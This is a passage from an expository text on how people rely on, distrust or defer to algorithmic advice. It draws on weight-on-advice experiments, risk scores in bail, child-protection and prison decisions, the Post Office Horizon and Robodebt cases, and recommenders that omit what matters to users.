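Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. They measured weight on advice, which is how far a person moves from their first answer towards the advice:

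weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A weight of zero means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of one means that they adopted it. In one experiment, 202 people guessed how heavy a man in a photograph was, saw advice of 163 pounds, and guessed again. Someone who went from 143 pounds to 152 would have moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.45. That was the average when the researchers attributed the advice to an algorithm. When they attributed the same advice to other people, the average was 0.30, equivalent to moving from 143 pounds to 149.

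The algorithm label also raised the weight from 0.21 to 0.37 when people predicted the popularity of songs, and from 0.26 to 0.38 when they predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

People can give advice a high weight without over-relying on it. The man weighed 164 pounds, so people would have done better to adopt the advice completely. In a further experiment, the researchers told some participants that the advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that it came from an algorithm based on 314 people's estimates. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have given the single person a weight of about 0.5 and the algorithm a weight of about 1. They gave the person 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34, so they relied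 more on the algorithm but underused its advice by a wider margin.

### When people turn away from the algorithm

The two papers' results differ partly because some of Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make errors. Logg's participants learned nothing about the algorithm's past accuracy, and the people in Dietvorst's experiments who hadn't seen any forecasts were more confident in the model than in themselves. *We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2020), a review of 118 experiments, cites a study in which people showed no general preference for human advice but, after receiving wrong advice, cut their use of automated advice more than their use of human advice.

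But people can be averse to an algorithm without seeing it fail. In experiments that Chugunova and Sele describe, participants resisted a medical AI even when told it was more accurate than a human. Experience can also reduce aversion. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, cites forecasting tasks in which people used an algorithm more as they learned from feedback how it compared with their own judgement.

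According to *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. MIT Sloan reports that this analysis covered more than 160 studies and 80,000 participants. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results on consumers and found a slight average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They concluded that resistance depends heavily on context and often on how researchers study it.

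But a difference in task can't explain why Dietvorst and Logg disagreed, because Logg's group reused the airline task. Without any information about past accuracy, 88% of people bet on the algorithm over another participant, and 66% bet on it over themselves. The gap suggests that some apparent distrust of algorithms is really attachment to one's own judgement. Similarly, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, more because they overrated their own information than because they underrated the AI.

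Experts may be especially attached to their own judgement. Logg and colleagues gave the same four questions to 70 US national security professionals and 301 online participants. The professionals gave less weight to all advice, and they forecast less accurately than the online participants when the advice came from an algorithm. The accuracy result rests on three forecasts, and for one of them the advice was a 12% chance of an event that happened. Experts may also feel more accountable for the consequences of an algorithm's mistakes, which is why experienced workers resisted one in a study Irlenbusch cites. But expertise doesn't always lead to distrust, as shown by the airline pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message.

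Chugunova and Sele's explanation is that people readily accept an algorithm's support but dislike giving up authority over the decision. To use the algorithm, Dietvorst's participants had to commit in advance to letting it make all their paid forecasts, whereas people in the weight-on-advice experiments made the final judgment themselves. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. In another experiment, aversion to a medical AI disappeared when researchers presented it as supporting a doctor instead of replacing one.

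Chugunova and Sele call this a hypothesis that rests on relatively few studies. The 66% who bet on the algorithm over themselves gave up the final say, which is evidence against a strict version of the hypothesis. Irlenbusch describes later experiments in which people underused both human and AI agents, even when the agents were clearly better than they were. The reluctance to give up control may therefore have little to do with algorithms. People also sometimes want to give up control. In two experiments with real donations, participants delegated moral choices to an AI more often than to another person, which let them shift the responsibility.

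### Cadets and aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tried to measure over-reliance and distrust in one experiment. In 2025 they tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022.

In each of ten scenarios, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most scenarios they then received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested (high confidence) or still in testing (low confidence).

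The public changed their answers in 23% of the scenarios with advice, and the cadets in 14%. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the public switched at almost the same rate either way. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. Listening more to a tested adviser is sensible, but it couldn't improve anyone's score here because the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

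The researchers counted mistakes in the easier scenarios with AI advice, where people could see everything they needed to check it. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of these scenarios and the cadets in 3.9%. The advice was wrong in only about half of them, so the rates when the AI was wrong were about 18% and 8%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. Military training may explain the difference, as the researchers suggest, but the cadets also took the test three years later, when AI tools were more familiar.

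Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of these scenarios, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. Their totals cast doubt on this. If half the scenarios contained correct advice, a 45% total means people rejected it about 90% of the time, apparently because the count includes everyone who kept their answer, even those whose first answer already matched the advice. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about over-reliance than about distrust.

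*Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) found that the AI label made a large difference in the trust game described earlier. The players had money at stake, and following the AI against their own judgement often led to worse results for them and for third parties. The researchers concluded that merely knowing advice comes from an AI makes people over-rely on it. The aircraft experiment suggests this isn't true of every task. The label may have mattered less there because the cadets could look at the aircraft, while players in the trust game had to guess at a stranger's intentions.

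### Less sure after saying no

People can reject advice and still be affected by it. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment with 440 people that Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld published in August 2026. After a short conversation, each participant decided how much money to give another player and predicted how much the other had given them. They rated their confidence, saw an estimate labelled as an AI's, and made a final prediction. The researchers had set the estimate above or below each person's first prediction.

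Confidence fell after the advice, and it fell further among people who rejected it. Weight on advice would not show this effect, because it is zero for anyone who keeps their answer. But every participant received advice, so some of the fall may have come from rating the same judgement twice. The people who rejected the advice may also have differed from the others to begin with.

Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the AI's estimate, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. Confidence made less difference to whether people took the advice when they were poor judges of their own accuracy.

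The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports on another experiment, in which AI advice raised people's confidence from 30% to 76% and lowered their accuracy from 27% to 9%. People said "I don't know" 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time with it. Advice may lower people's confidence when it contradicts an answer they already have, and raise it when they don't have one.

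### Trusting too little and too much

Over-reliance and distrust are compatible, because someone who doesn't distinguish good advice from bad can trust good advice too little and bad advice too much. In the photograph example, someone who first guesses 143 pounds and gives all advice a weight of 0.45 ends at 152 when the advice is 163. They are still 12 pounds below the truth and should have trusted the advice more. If the advice had been 123, they would have ended at 134, which is 30 pounds off instead of 21, and should have trusted it less. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) likewise describe ignoring accurate advice and relying too much on inaccurate advice as common problems of using AI as an adviser.

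Which mistake is more common depends on conditions. Aversion occurs mainly when people deliberately choose between a computer and their own judgement, especially after watching the computer err. Over-reliance is a greater danger when people are busy or can't easily check the computer's advice. But one person can show both in the same task. The students in Skitka's flight simulation thought their computer aid was less reliable than it was, yet still followed most of its wrong instructions. The fact-checkers whom Agarwal and colleagues studied gave the AI's predictions too little weight, but also put in less effort when the AI was confident. Telling them to trust the AI more might lead them to give its predictions more weight, but it wouldn't make them put in more effort.

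## From 2016: judges and caseworkers with risk scores

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began showing its child-protection hotline staff a computer-generated risk score for most reported families. Courts, prisons and job centres use similar scores to estimate whether someone will miss a court date, commit another crime or stay out of work. The loss from a wrong score falls mainly on a defendant or a child rather than on the official who uses it. By the checking rule described earlier, an official who ignores that loss will check the score too little. But officials also risk blame when a decision goes wrong, which can make them more or less likely to follow a score.

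### How a score becomes a recommendation

A risk score only puts people in order. Turning it into a recommendation requires a cut-off, and someone has to choose one.

In Kentucky, court officers scored defendants with a checklist that dealt mostly with criminal history. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. An officer phoned a judge with the risk level, and the judge decided within a few minutes whether to require money bail. In June 2011, a new state law recommended releasing all low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail.

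Albright (2024) points out in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that this cut-off was a policy choice. Judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without requiring money. To match that practice, the legislature would have recommended release for scores below 4, but it chose scores below 14, which covered 90% of cases. A judge who rejected the recommendation may therefore have accepted the risk estimate but disagreed with the legislature about how much risk to take.

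| Decision | What the computer or checklist produces | What follows from it | How an official can disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail, Kentucky | 0 to 24 points | Below 14, release without money | Give a brief reason |
| Sentencing, Virginia | Points for non-violent offenders | Low totals, an alternative to prison | Impose prison anyway |
| Child protection, Allegheny County | A score from 1 to 20 | For some scores of 18 or more, a "mandatory" investigation | Get a supervisor's approval |
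| Help for the unemployed, Poland (2014 to 2019) | One of three profiles | The kinds of help on offer | Change the profile |

### What agreement can hide

Like the haulage firm's log, a record of how often officials agree with a score doesn't show why they agree. They may have judged each case themselves and reached the same conclusion, the cases may have been easy, or they may not have examined the cases at all. Researchers in a laboratory can separate these explanations by hiding the advice from some participants, but they can rarely do so in a real court. Courts also often can't find out whether a score was right. A judge who detains a defendant because of a high score never learns whether that person would have come back for trial.

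Catalonia's prisons have used the RisCanvi tool for about 15 years to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. Professionals make the final assessment, which matches the algorithm's in the great majority of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, sees this agreement as a sign that people accept the computer's evaluation by default. But Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied the tool, finds it about as accurate as human experts, more lenient than they are, and useful for making decisions consistent.

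Similar accuracy would not by itself produce so much agreement. If staff and a computer each sorted the same 1,000 prisoners into two groups, and each got 800 right with unrelated mistakes, they would agree on only 680: 640 whom both judged correctly and 40 whom both got wrong. If they agreed on 970 instead, both would be wrong about 185. The staff would correct just 15 of the computer's 200 mistakes and add 15 of their own.

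Deference could explain this, but so could shared information. RisCanvi calculates its estimate from what prison staff record about a prisoner, so if they misjudge the prisoner's history or attitude, the mistake affects both their own assessment and RisCanvi's. *El Estado algorítmico*, a study of RisCanvi and of a Spanish police tool for domestic violence, concludes that the human oversight European law requires is ineffective in practice. But it draws on legal, technical and institutional documents, which can't show what the staff would have decided without a score.

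Poland's job centres used a computerised questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, and counsellors changed fewer than one profile in 100. It seems unlikely that counsellors judging independently would have agreed with the questionnaire that often. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, criticised the system for giving counsellors little real discretion. Counsellors were short of time and some feared trouble with their supervisors, so the low rate of changes need not mean that they trusted the computer. Poland abolished the profiles in 2019 after its constitutional court ruled against the way the government had introduced them.

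### Kentucky's bail judges

Kentucky's 2011 reform offers better evidence because the recommendation changed while the scoring method stayed the same. Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, first studied it by comparing bail decisions before and after the law took effect. She found that the way judges set bail changed markedly but the number of people released rose only slightly, and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) then examined Kentucky together with Virginia's sentencing scores. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, which summarises their report, lists as a key finding that many judges ignore the recommendations.

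Albright refined the comparison using about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. High-risk defendants received no recommendation before or after the reform, so they served as a comparison group. For everyone else, the recommendation increased release without money bail by 15 percentage points, from a baseline of 31%. Judges still required money bail or ordered detention in about half of the cases where the law recommended release without it.

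A second comparison used defendants on either side of the cut-off. After the reform, release without money bail was 13.7 percentage points more common just below a score of 14 than just above it. Part of this gap had other causes, since judges also heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and more of the high-risk defendants had a previous felony conviction. Those differences also existed before the reform, when the gap was 6.1 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 7.6 points for the recommendation, an increase of almost half over the 16% of defendants with a score of 14 who were released this way.

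The law had also required judges to consider the risk level, so some may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright estimates that judges had already considered it in about 81% of cases, and adjusting for the remaining cases reduces the effect to 6.2 points. She also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges could easily see without a formula that these people were low-risk, yet the recommendation still raised their rate of release without money by 14 to 15 points, from 66%.

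The recommendation therefore changed decisions without giving judges much new information. Albright argues that it gave them cover. Kentucky elects its judges, and a judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime can point out that the legislature recommended it. The results fit this explanation, but they would look much the same if judges felt that they ought to respect a new law. Neither motive amounts to automation bias, because a judge can act on either while thinking carefully about the defendant. The 15 points can't count as over-reliance either, because the data don't show that the extra releases were mistakes.

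The recommendation also affected defendants unequally by race, increasing release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. If every judge had followed it, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to be released without money bail, because their risk scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points. Before the reform, Black and white defendants with the same score had usually fared about equally.

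Most of this racial difference arose between judges, rather than from individual judges following the advice for white defendants and overriding it for Black ones. When Albright allowed each judge to respond to the reform differently, the racial difference in its effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. For each additional 10 percentage points of Black defendants in a judge's caseload, the judge's response to the recommendation was about four points smaller for all defendants. Albright suggests that judges with more Black defendants expected less political protection from the recommendation, although they also worked in different places and may have differed in other ways. A statewide recommendation that officials are free to ignore can thus widen a racial gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike.

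Whether judges should have followed such scores more closely depends on how good their overrides were. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied this in a bail system that assigned cases to judges almost at random. Because some judges released more people than others, the researchers could estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most of them did no better than if they had chosen at random. For most of these judges, relying on the algorithm too little was a worse mistake than relying on it too much. The remaining 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make better use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking recent events.

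### Hotline staff and a faulty score

Allegheny County's hotline staff decide whether to send a social worker to investigate a reported family. They hear the caller's account and can search hundreds of items of public data about the people involved. The scoring tool uses the same data to estimate how likely each child is to be removed from home and how likely each is to be reported again. It converts each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and shows staff the highest one in the family. If any child scores at least 18 for removal, staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

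For more than a year, staff saw some wrong scores because a fault made database searches return zeros where they should have found, for example, a history with the welfare system. The fault created an experiment that nobody could ethically have planned with real children. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared the correct ones with those staff had seen. They analysed 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those that the law required staff to investigate.

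| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Correct score called for "mandatory" investigation, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct score called for "mandatory" investigation, after the tool | 71% |
| Tool displayed "mandatory" | 66% |
| Tool displayed "mandatory" by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | About 30% |

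The first two rows suggest the tool influenced staff. The county investigated about 45% of all reports both before and after, but afterward it investigated more of the high-risk families. The last two rows indicate that staff didn't follow the scores blindly. Among families with similar displayed scores, staff were about twice as likely to investigate those whose risk the tool had underestimated. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in the same score range.

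Staff were less successful with false alarms. They still investigated 57% of the families that the tool had flagged by mistake, and below the highest scores they showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high. Some of these families may have been close to the threshold and worth a visit anyway. Staff also had good reason to be cautious because overriding the flag required a supervisor's approval and a missed case of abuse could be fatal.

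De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the job helped. Staff could look up the records that the tool had misread, had time to do so, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They had to listen to the call whatever the score was, so they couldn't miss a family with a low score in the way that a radiologist can miss a tumour on an unmarked X-ray. New staff who have always had a score might not do as well. The staff seem to have compensated for individual wrong scores without discovering that the tool was faulty, perhaps because it displayed only the final score and none of the data behind it.

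There are two reasons for caution about how well the staff did. First, the recalculated score is still only an estimate of risk, though a better one, and it drew on records as they stood later. An investigation can change those records, for instance by identifying a different adult as the suspected abuser. If that raised the recalculated score, staff would appear to have spotted a risk that only the investigation revealed. The researchers think such changes probably affected the scores less than the fault did. Second, social workers visited only the families that staff selected, so the opened cases provide little evidence about children whom staff wrongly left out.

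Where the correct score called for an investigation, staff were about as likely to investigate when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low as when it was right. If the displayed score didn't affect these decisions, it is unclear why investigations of such families rose from 58% to 71% when the tool was introduced. There may have been too few large errors to reveal an effect, or the tool may have prompted staff to search the records more carefully in general.

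The study found no sign that the tool widened racial gaps. Later research in the same county, by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, found that staff narrowed them. Following the score alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children, but the gap in the staff's actual decisions was nine points. Discretion had the opposite effect in Kentucky.

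People also use faulty recommendations selectively when no algorithm is involved. In Maryland, officials sometimes miscalculated the sentence that state guidelines recommended. De-Arteaga and colleagues recount that, for violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low but discounted those that were mistakenly high.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for officials following advice more readily because it matches a stereotype. They tested for this and for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted the prediction. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

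| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm more than the expert | Followed advice more when it matched a stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 members of the public | No | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 members of the public | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

The second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that faces negative stereotypes, and this effect was similar whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

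The civil servants showed no such pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, with the help of a risk model that used nationality. The government resigned over it in January 2021. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. Their profession or training might also explain the difference, and the experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because no civil servants took part before the scandal. The support for selective adherence therefore comes from one sample of the public, not from the officials whose decisions prompted the research.

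None of the three experiments found automation bias in the sense of people deferring more to an algorithm than to an expert. Participants could still have given too much weight to both. The results are evidence against a special faith in computers, but they don't establish how often people follow wrong advice of any kind.

If selective adherence does occur at work, an overall agreement rate will hide it. Suppose a score flags 100 people in each of two groups for a fraud inquiry and is equally reliable for both. Officials accept 80 of the flags in one group and 60 in the other. Their overall agreement rate is 70%, which gives little sign of blind deference, but they investigate the first group a third more often. Making the score fairer would not remove this difference, because it comes from how officials respond to the score. Kentucky's racial gap is weak evidence of selective adherence,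 since it came mostly from differences between judges.

### When an institution defers, and when nobody reviews the case

Institutions can also treat a computer's output as fact. From 1999 the British Post Office recorded its branches' transactions in Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the local manager responsible. Many managers covered the shortfall from their own savings. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, mostly for theft or false accounting.

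The Post Office relied on Horizon's figures to decide whether money was missing, and therefore whether to suspect someone of taking it, although the system made no recommendations. Managers had little chance to contest the figures because they couldn't examine the underlying data. Courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence. When hundreds of managers reported shortfalls they couldn't explain, the Post Office treated the reports as separate cases of dishonesty or carelessness rather than as a warning about Horizon. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions.

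Automation bias explains only part of this. In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had given evidence for the prosecution without disclosing bugs he knew about. The Post Office kept defending Horizon in court for six more years. An investigator who assumed in 2003 that the computer must be right was deferring to it, but senior people who had read such warnings also had convictions, money and a reputation to protect.

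A US missile strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 and killed at least 175 people, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). It is similarly unclear to outsiders whether anyone involved accepted a computer's output that they could have checked. Three sources told CNN that the military had ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Some press reports citing officials also name over-reliance on AI among the causes, but former officials cited by Military Times blamed humans, not AI. Palantir, which makes the targeting software, disputes that it was at fault. On 2 July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the government had not formally released the Pentagon's findings.

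Australia's Robodebt scheme failed in a different way. From 2015 to 2019 the government used it to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost their job would have earned A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. They would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when they had correctly reported earning nothing.

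Officials used to look into such mismatches themselves, for example by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt the computer sent out letters, and people had to prove they didn't owe the money, sometimes with payslips several years old. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$721 million to about 373,000 people, and in 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

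The mistake was in the rule, which the computer applied as its designers intended. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. Automation bias is the wrong diagnosis, because for most debts no official received a recommendation and failed to question it. Training caseworkers to be more sceptical would have done little for people whose debts no caseworker had examined.

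## From 2018: what the recommended option leaves out

A recommender can be accurate and still recommend the wrong option, because it ranks options only by what its designers chose to measure. Suppose a woman is choosing a care home for her father. A comparison site gives each home a score out of 100 for inspection results, staffing and price, and recommends the one with the highest score. She also cares about how easily she can visit and whether her father can keep his dog, but the site has no data on either. In the table, f is the site's score and g is the value, in the same points, that she would put on everything else if she thought it through.

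| Care home | f | g | f + g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashgrove | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Beechwood | 84 | 25 | 109 |
| Cedar Court | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The site recommends Ashgrove. Following that recommendation loses the family 14 points, the difference between the highest f + g among the three homes (109) and Ashgrove's (95). The site's scores contain no error, yet Ashgrove is the worst of the three homes for this family. An experiment that used the site's own measure as the ground truth would count Ashgrove as the right answer.

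The loss also equals the 20 points by which Beechwood beats Ashgrove on g, minus the six points by which Ashgrove leads on f. Leaving out a factor therefore does no harm if it is about the same for every option. If all three homes were round the corner and took dogs, she could safely follow the site. But better data on staffing would not help her, and a longer list could increase her loss. If the site added a home two hours away that scored 93 on f and zero on g, it would recommend that home, and the loss would rise to 16 points.

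### Whether bail judges had other aims

In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, and two colleagues named this problem in a study of bail in New York City. They called something an omitted payoff if it matters to a decision but the recommender doesn't predict or maximise it. New York law required judges to focus on the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court, so the researchers trained an algorithm to predict that risk. In simulations, using the algorithm reduced missed court dates by up to about 25% without jailing more people.

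The researchers used differences in leniency between judges to deal with the missing outcomes of jailed defendants, as Ludwig and Mullainathan explain in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (2021). Suppose a court assigns cases almost at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 defendants in 100 while a strict one releases 80. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, have the algorithm choose ten to jail, and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. They know how everyone in both groups behaved, because a judge released them all.

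Judges' aims other than court attendance didn't explain the algorithm's advantage. A judge who seemed bad at predicting missed court dates might have been trying to prevent violence, or to avoid jailing too many Black defendants. If so, an algorithm that considered only court attendance should have done worse than the judges on those other aims. But the researchers found that it did better on re-arrests and violent crime, and that it could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities.

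The test covers only aims that leave a record. A judge who released a risky defendant because the defendant was a small child's only carer would still appear to have made a mistake. Bail is a favourable case for an algorithm, as Ludwig and Mullainathan point out, because the decision is legally supposed to depend on little besides risk. A sentence also depends on culpability, remorse and what society thinks the crime deserves, so a reoffending score omits much more of what matters. Courts nevertheless use predictions of reoffending for bail, sentencing and probation, according to *Judging facts, judging norms*.

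### Health costs in place of health

Designers often can't measure what matters directly, so they use a stand-in. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of a class of commercial tools that the industry applies to about 200 million Americans a year. A large hospital used the tool to find patients with complex needs for a program that offered extra help from nurses and more appointments. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically. For others above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked the patient's own doctor to consider the program.

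The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care cost $1,801 a year less for Black patients than for white patients, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, and white patients had 3.8.

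Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that closing this gap would raise the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real algorithm probably couldn't achieve that, because the calculation swaps patients according to illnesses recorded during the year the algorithm was predicting. When the researchers trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, the top 3% of patients was 14.1% Black if the algorithm predicted cost and 26.7% Black, nearly double, if it predicted chronic conditions.

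Predicting illness made the algorithm worse at finding expensive patients. The 3% of patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the algorithm that predicted cost. A hospital that mainly wants to save money might reasonably prefer to predict cost, although Obermeyer and colleagues note that such programmes don't reduce costs overall. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to predict a combination of cost and health instead, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

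The doctors saw further information about their patients and could have made up for the omission, but they seem to have done very little. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but chance could easily explain that difference. If the hospital had instead picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level, 26.9% of the group would have been Black. The doctors may have trusted the score too much, or they may have lacked the time to go through the records. Other eligibility rules also limited whom they could enrol.

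### Passengers, defendants and patients with asthma

Sometimes a recommendation leaves out its effect on people other than the user. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes a ride-hailing app whose pricing algorithm encouraged drivers to move to places where no passengers needed them. Their departure created a shortage, which raised fares. A driver who checked this advice against his own earnings might well have found it excellent, because passengers paid the higher fares. The institute also mentions a rental platform's pricing tool, marketed as a way to maximise profit, that allegedly fixed prices unlawfully.

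A recommendation can also leave out a person's right to a fair procedure. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court ruled on the case of Eric Loomis, whom a judge had sentenced to six years in prison after reading a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated him a high risk. The company kept its method secret, and Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score without knowing how the company had calculated it. The court upheld the sentence but ruled that a score must not be the deciding factor in a sentence and that judges must receive a written warning about the tool's limits.

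Loomis wanted the chance to contest the score, so proof that it was accurate would not have answered his objection. Ludwig and Mullainathan make the same point about the American defendant's right to confront an accuser, which means little if the defence can't examine the algorithm. Robodebt also denied people a fair procedure by making them prove that they owed nothing.

Points may be a poor way to represent a right. Following the organisation theorist James March, *Making Choices Rational* contrasts decisions in which people compare the consequences of each option with decisions in which they ask what someone in their role ought to do in the situation. A judge who believes that nobody should go to prison on secret evidence rules that option out rather than taking ten points off for secrecy. The f + g model can describe this only by making g so negative that no value of f could make up for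 it.

A recommendation can also leave out facts about the case or the place. In 2015 the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues described an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A hospital that followed the rule would have withheld that care from patients who needed it. Any doctor on the ward could have explained the pattern, but the model had no data on the reason for it.

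Ludwig and Mullainathan describe the algorithm's dataset as "longer" and the human's as "wider". An algorithm can draw on far more cases than any doctor or judge will ever see, but the doctor or judge often has more information about the current case.

### What people click and what they want

Recommenders for films, news and social media mostly learn from behaviour, which can differ from what people would choose on reflection. Morewedge (2024), in *Why Algorithm-Generated Recommendations Fall Short*, gives the example of Netflix users who put documentaries such as *Planet Earth* on their watch lists but then binge *Bridgerton*. A system trained on what they watch will recommend more shows like *Bridgerton*.

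A watch list doesn't prove that people would be better off with documentaries. They may have added *Planet Earth* because they like to see themselves as people who watch it, and they may enjoy *Bridgerton* without regret. An experiment with Facebook is better evidence, because its participants lived both with and without the site. Researchers paid users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The users spent more time with their families and reported feeling better, and many stayed away after the payments stopped. Morewedge infers that many had been using Facebook out of habit. Their staying away supports this, although users willing to give up Facebook for money may have valued it less than others did.

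How long a company measures behaviour also matters. When Meta, which owns Facebook, began sending only the most relevant notifications, visits fell at first but later recovered and grew. A system that measured the effect over only a few days would have kept sending the less relevant ones.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that people use such systems to predict one thing in the hope of learning another. In one of their examples, an algorithm that imitates radiologists learns the diagnoses they make in the moment, although the hospital wants the ones they would make after careful thought. If the radiologists were tired or hurried, the algorithm's diagnoses may reflect that on every image.

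### Why a good enough score hides the rest

A satisficer is especially likely to miss an omitted payoff. If the woman choosing a care home will accept any score of 80 or more, she stops searching when she sees Ashgrove's 90. A poor mark for visiting might have put her off, but the site doesn't rate visiting, and the omission doesn't lower Ashgrove's score.

A single score also encourages people to set a single threshold. Simon's 1955 paper allowed for several, one for each thing a person cares about. If the woman required at least 80 on f and at least 20 on g, only Beechwood would pass. But the site prompts her to think only about the first threshold, so she has to think of the second herself.

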